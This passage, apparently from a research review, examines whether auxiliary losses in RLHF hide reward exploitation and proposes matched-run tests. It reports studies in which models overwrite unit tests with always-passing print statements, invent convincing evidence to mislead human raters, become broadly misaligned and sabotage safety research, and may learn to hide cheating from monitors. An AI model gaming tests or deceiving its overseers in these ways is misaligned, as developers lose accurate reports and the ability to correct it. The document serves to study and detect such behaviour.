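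On three language tasks, Rita and colleagues report performance comparable to carefully tuned baselines, with less overoptimization. Their method also avoids the compute-intensive tuning that a KL penalty needs. However, it uses the demonstrations in the reward, so these results don't show what adding a supervised loss to PPO or GRPO would do.

### Recent work on online RLHF

More recent work focuses on correcting the reward. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds on the gold-reward design and applies its correction to the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study training in which the developer repeatedly refits the reward model to comparisons of the policy's latest responses. They show that refitting, which should expose the reward model's errors,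 can also reinforce them, because a policy that exploits an error determines which data the reward model is trained on next. Their method lowers a response's score when further training would make the reward model rate it lower.

The test of the score correction used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. A separate model then compared the final policies' answers to TruthfulQA questions. The policy trained with corrected scores won 440 comparisons against the policy trained in the standard way, lost 256 and tied 121. That correction relied on a simulated human judge, which would not be available in practice. A policy trained with a correction estimated from successive reward models won 242, lost 201 and tied 374.

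Each policy in this experiment used a supervised loss to learn to reproduce the responses it had selected, and the two differed only in how they selected them. The supervised loss therefore did not by itself protect against overoptimization. When the reward model chooses the targets, a policy that imitates them also learns the reward model's errors. A supervised term can counter those errors only if its targets come from a source that doesn't share them.

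Neither Rita and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues compare gold reward over the course of two online runs that differ only in whether they include a supervised loss on independent demonstrations. No published experiment with a learned reward model appears to have isolated the term this way. The closest comparison is the summarization experiment by Paulus, Xiong and Socher, which used ROUGE as the reward instead of a learned model.

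## Testing whether an auxiliary loss hides reward exploitation

Until someone publishes such an experiment, developers have to find out for themselves whether an auxiliary loss reduces reward exploitation or only makes it harder to notice. The second possibility, the masking claim, is that the policy looks normal on the usual tests but still earns reward through the reward model's errors. Developers can test this claim with matched training runs, but only once they define "masking" clearly.

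### Benchmark repair, delay and mitigation

Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, and a developer adds pretraining text to the policy's updates. The term could have any of these effects:

- **Benchmark repair.** Translation scores recover because the documents contain French, but answers to the training prompts are as padded as before. The developer loses a warning sign and the exploitation continues.
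- **Delay.** The term takes up part of each update, so the policy learns the reward more slowly and the padding appears later. A developer who stops early enough never sees it.
- **Mitigation.** The policy earns the same proxy reward with better answers, so gold reward is higher at that level of proxy reward.

Only benchmark repair and delay count as masking, and a single auxiliary loss term can cause both. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the "proxy gap" as gold reward minus proxy reward. Here the gap is proxy reward minus gold reward, so a larger gap is worse.

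### The test, step by step

1. Train several runs with the term and several without it, from the same checkpoint and with the same prompts, reward model and settings.
2. At regular checkpoints, score gold reward on the reinforcement learning prompts, or on unseen prompts of the same kind.
3. Compare checkpoints that have equal proxy reward, and then checkpoints that have equal KL divergence from the starting policy.
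4. Keep training well past the planned stop.
5. Remove the term and continue.

One run of each kind is not enough, because exploitation begins at very different times in runs with identical settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) trained small Qwen models on programming problems with known loopholes, in 325 runs, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the responses cheated. The main evaluation ran each of eight training recipes ten times. When the ten runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' median onsets differed by about 24% on average. A term that seems to delay exploitation from step 100 to step 120 may therefore have done nothing. Complete separation between the two groups would happen by luck 1 time in 20 with three runs of each kind, and 1 time in 252 with five.

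The learning rate also changed the onset in these experiments, and an added term can act partly like a lower learning rate for the reward. To separate the two effects, a third group of runs can omit the term and use a learning rate low enough that proxy reward rises at the same pace as in the runs with the term.

Gold reward needs to cover the training prompts because benchmarks close to the replay data mainly show whether replay worked. Some tasks allow an exact measure. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the model solves Countdown arithmetic puzzles and can edit the program that tests its answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is right, so a response with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0 is a hack. Khalifa and colleagues used the true reward only for evaluation. For open-ended answers, the developer could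 use a much larger reward model trained on separate labels, or experts with plenty of time. Either is useful only to the extent that it doesn't share the proxy's errors.

When runs are compared at equal proxy reward, any difference in the gap comes only from gold reward, so the arbitrary zero points of the two scores cancel out. But this comparison can mislead on its own. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL divergence without changing gold reward. Past the peak in gold reward, a penalized run would therefore reach a given proxy reward at a smaller divergence, where gold reward is still higher. The penalty would seem to mitigate exploitation even though it had not raised the best gold reward that training could reach. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence, and comparing their peak gold rewards, would reveal the mistake.

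KL divergence cannot replace gold reward, because an exploit may barely change it. If 1% of the starting policy's responses contain a word that the reward model overrates, raising that share to 99% requires only 4.5 nats of divergence. Two runs with a divergence of 50 nats could easily differ in whether the policy overuses the word.

Training past the planned stop can reveal exploitation that recedes and then returns. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. At first, many responses replaced the tests but still failed, because the model's own solutions could not pass the new ones. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted real solutions, so a developer who stopped at step 20 could have concluded that the problem had gone away. The models then went back to replacing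 the tests, now with print statements that always pass, and cheating dominated the rest of training. This pattern appeared in all five seeds for both models.

A later onset of exploitation is also weak evidence about how much exploitation there will be in the end. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment with a deliberate flaw in the reward, a bonus of half a standard deviation for any response containing the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering exploited the bonus sooner than models that answered directly, but both ended up close to the maximum. A developer can plant a similar flaw in a pilot run to check that the test works, since it is obvious which responses exploit it.

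Removing the term shows whether its effect lasts. The developer should continue training one copy of the policy without the term and another with it, keeping the size of the reward-driven updates the same in both. If exploitation appears much faster after removal than in the runs that never had the term, the policy had probably already learned the exploit and the term was suppressing it. If it appears at about the same pace, the term prevented the policy from learning the exploit, but only while the term was active. This also matters for demonstration terms whose weight decays, because the decay gradually removes the term.

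Later training can reveal problems that behavioral checks miss. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to cheat on programming tests without becoming misaligned in other ways. The model expressed the belief when questioned and defended it in debate. But after reinforcement learning on tasks it could cheat on, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The documents were not an auxiliary loss, but the result is a good reason to keep testing a fix after training resumes.

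### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains one policy with a pretraining term and one without it, and plans to stop at step 3,000. Both rewards start at zero and the benchmark average starts at 70. For simplicity, both runs have the same gold reward and KL divergence at any given proxy reward.

| Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Step reached, without / with the term | Benchmark average, without / with the term |
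|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1,000 / 2,000 | 67 / 70 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1,500 / 3,000 | 66 / 70 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,000 / 4,000 | 64 / 69 |
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 3,000 / 6,000 | 60 / 69 |

At step 3,000, the gold reward is 0.95 with the term and 0.60 without it, the gap is 0.55 with it and 2.40 without, and the benchmark average is 70 with it and 60 without. A developer who compared the runs only at equal steps would conclude that the term had cut exploitation by more than three quarters.

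At equal proxy reward, the gap is the same in every row. The term halved the speed of training, and the run without it had the same gold reward of 0.95 at step 1,500. If the developer extends the run with the term to step 6,000, gold reward falls to 0.60 while the benchmark average stays at 69. At the same gold reward, the run without the term had a benchmark average of 60, which might have prompted someone to read its responses.

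The term still has a benefit in this example. At a gold reward of 0.95, the policy trained with it scores four points higher on the benchmarks than the policy trained without it. If the run with the term had instead reached a gold reward of 1.3 at a proxy reward of 3.0, that would have shown mitigation, because the run without the term never reached that gold reward at any stopping point.

In a real experiment, the curves would be noisy and would not match this neatly. The main patterns to look for are these:

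| Result with the term, compared with runs without it | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks recover, but gold reward is the same at equal proxy reward | Benchmark repair. Keep the term if those abilities matter, and correct the reward separately |
| Gold reward is higher at equal steps only | Delay. An earlier stop or a lower learning rate would do as much |
| Gold reward is higher at equal proxy reward, but its peak is no higher | No proof of mitigation. The term may be acting like a KL penalty |
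| Gold reward is higher at equal proxy reward and equal KL, and its peak is higher | Mitigation, at least while the term is active |
| Gold reward is lower at equal proxy reward | The term adds to the problem. Check its data for the exploit |
| Proxy reward levels off before it reaches the other runs' range | No verdict yet. Compare the range that both share, then lower the term's weight |

### The nearest observed cases

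In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to exploit programming environments during reinforcement learning. According to Jose and Stastny, the models also became misaligned in broader ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic's researchers then gave these models RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like evaluations, so a developer who ran only those would have thought the problem solved. But up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some evaluations of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps.

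Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed good and bad data in supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to what a demonstration loss does. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations, then asked it open-ended questions such as how to make money quickly. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. When they trained the model on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, the rate under the coding prompt was only 0.41%.

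Human approval can hide errors too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for the chosen answer, and to write programs. The researchers could check correctness on both tasks. For the questions, they tried two learned rewards, a general one based on public chatbot comparisons and one trained on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes per question or ten per program.

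| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Share of human judgments that were wrong, before / after | Share of wrong answers that people accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

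Correctness barely improved on either task. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward, not PPO itself. This makes quick human ratings a poor gold standard for the matched-run test on hard tasks.

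Together, these experiments show that masking is possible, but none tests whether an auxiliary loss, such as a pretraining, demonstration or entropy term, causes it. Anthropic's safety training was a separate stage, Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, and Wen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without an added loss term.

Two other experiments suggest that the effect of an auxiliary loss depends on the behavior it trains. Khalifa and colleagues collected solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat when it was trained with reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first fine-tuned on these solutions, it cheated on about 96% of problems in the final evaluation. The supervised training was a separate earlier stage, not an added loss term,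 but a demonstration loss on the same data would presumably keep training the model to cheat throughout the run.

By contrast, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports success with a regularizer added to GRPO on programming tasks. With ordinary GRPO, the model cheated 49.8% of the time under the system prompt that matched its training. With the regularizer, cheating fell to almost zero under all four system prompts tested, and most of the accuracy gain remained. This combination looks like mitigation, but the regularizer was designed to suppress unwanted behavior, so the result provides little evidence about replaying pretraining text.

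### The case for judging a retention term by its own aim

Ouyang and colleagues added pretraining text to recover lost abilities, and it largely did so. This retention term was never meant to prevent reward exploitation, so criticizing it for hiding exploitation may seem unfair. On this view, the term succeeded when benchmark scores recovered, and the error is treating that recovery as evidence about the reward.

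This objection is mostly right. A falling benchmark is also an unreliable sign of exploitation, since forgetting and exploitation can each occur without the other. Losing that sign matters little to a developer who tracks gold reward on the training prompts, but it matters more to a team that has been using general benchmarks as its only check.

InstructGPT's human ratings are also somewhat reassuring, since they hardly changed when the pretraining mix was on, but they might have noticeably improved if the mix had limited exploitation, and they did not. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about any such rating, although judging a response to an everyday request is usually easier than checking an argument about a 5,000-token passage in three minutes.

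A term that preserves ability might reduce exploitation indirectly. Wu and Tang found that cheating returned when honest solutions earned too little reward. When given easier problems, one of their two models kept solving them and never went back to cheating. When they limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. Replaying code might therefore help by keeping the policy able to write honest solutions, while a term heavy enough to slow learning on the task could increase cheating. Neither idea has direct evidence, because Wu and Tang's experiments did not include replay.

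### Detecting exploitation during the runs

Scoring gold reward at every checkpoint can take a lot of resources, and a single average doesn't show which exploit a policy has found. The simplest addition is a count of known exploits. Wu and Tang measured cheating on problems where the model could overwrite the tests and skill on problems where it could not, so cheating could not inflate the skill score. A matched-run test should report both scores for every run.

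The developer first needs a list of exploits. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes a separate agent that searches training environments for weaknesses. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer succeed. One exploit they had seen was downloading a newer version of a program that already contained the required repair. Such a search can't find every exploit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of the environments before training but describes the training itself as the real test, and its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run. In a matched comparison, any such fix must go into every run at the same point in training.

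Other methods use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing a response. Wu and Tang took pairs of sentences that differed in whether someone took a shortcut, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction. Scores along this direction separated cheating responses from others with an AUROC of 0.97, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating response scores higher than a randomly chosen other one (guessing gives 0.5). Similar directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.57. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports, based on tests on only one benchmark, that signs of cheating often appear in activations before they appear in the output.

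These detectors may not work on subtler exploits. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had almost perfectly detected misbehavior deliberately planted in another model, but their version did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF model. A developer should therefore check a detector against gold labels from the same run before relying on it.

For learned rewards, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only responses from the models before and after RLHF. The method trains a new reward model to tell the two sets of responses apart, then breaks that model's score into separate features. It finds the features that are unusually strong in a small set of known exploits and uses them to flag other suspicious responses. In three settings, including one with a bias toward length, the method detected exploitation with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared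 with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the proxy reward.

This method assumes that the reward and the KL penalty explain how the policy changed, so an auxiliary loss complicates it. If the policy also imitated demonstrations, the reconstructed reward will also reflect their style. Comparing responses from the runs with and without the auxiliary loss, at equal proxy reward, would help show which features the loss changed.

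During this test, the developer should keep the scores from any detector out of the training reward. Deng and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded for passing a monitor may learn to hide its cheating from that monitor. The detector scores could then appear to improve while the cheating continues.
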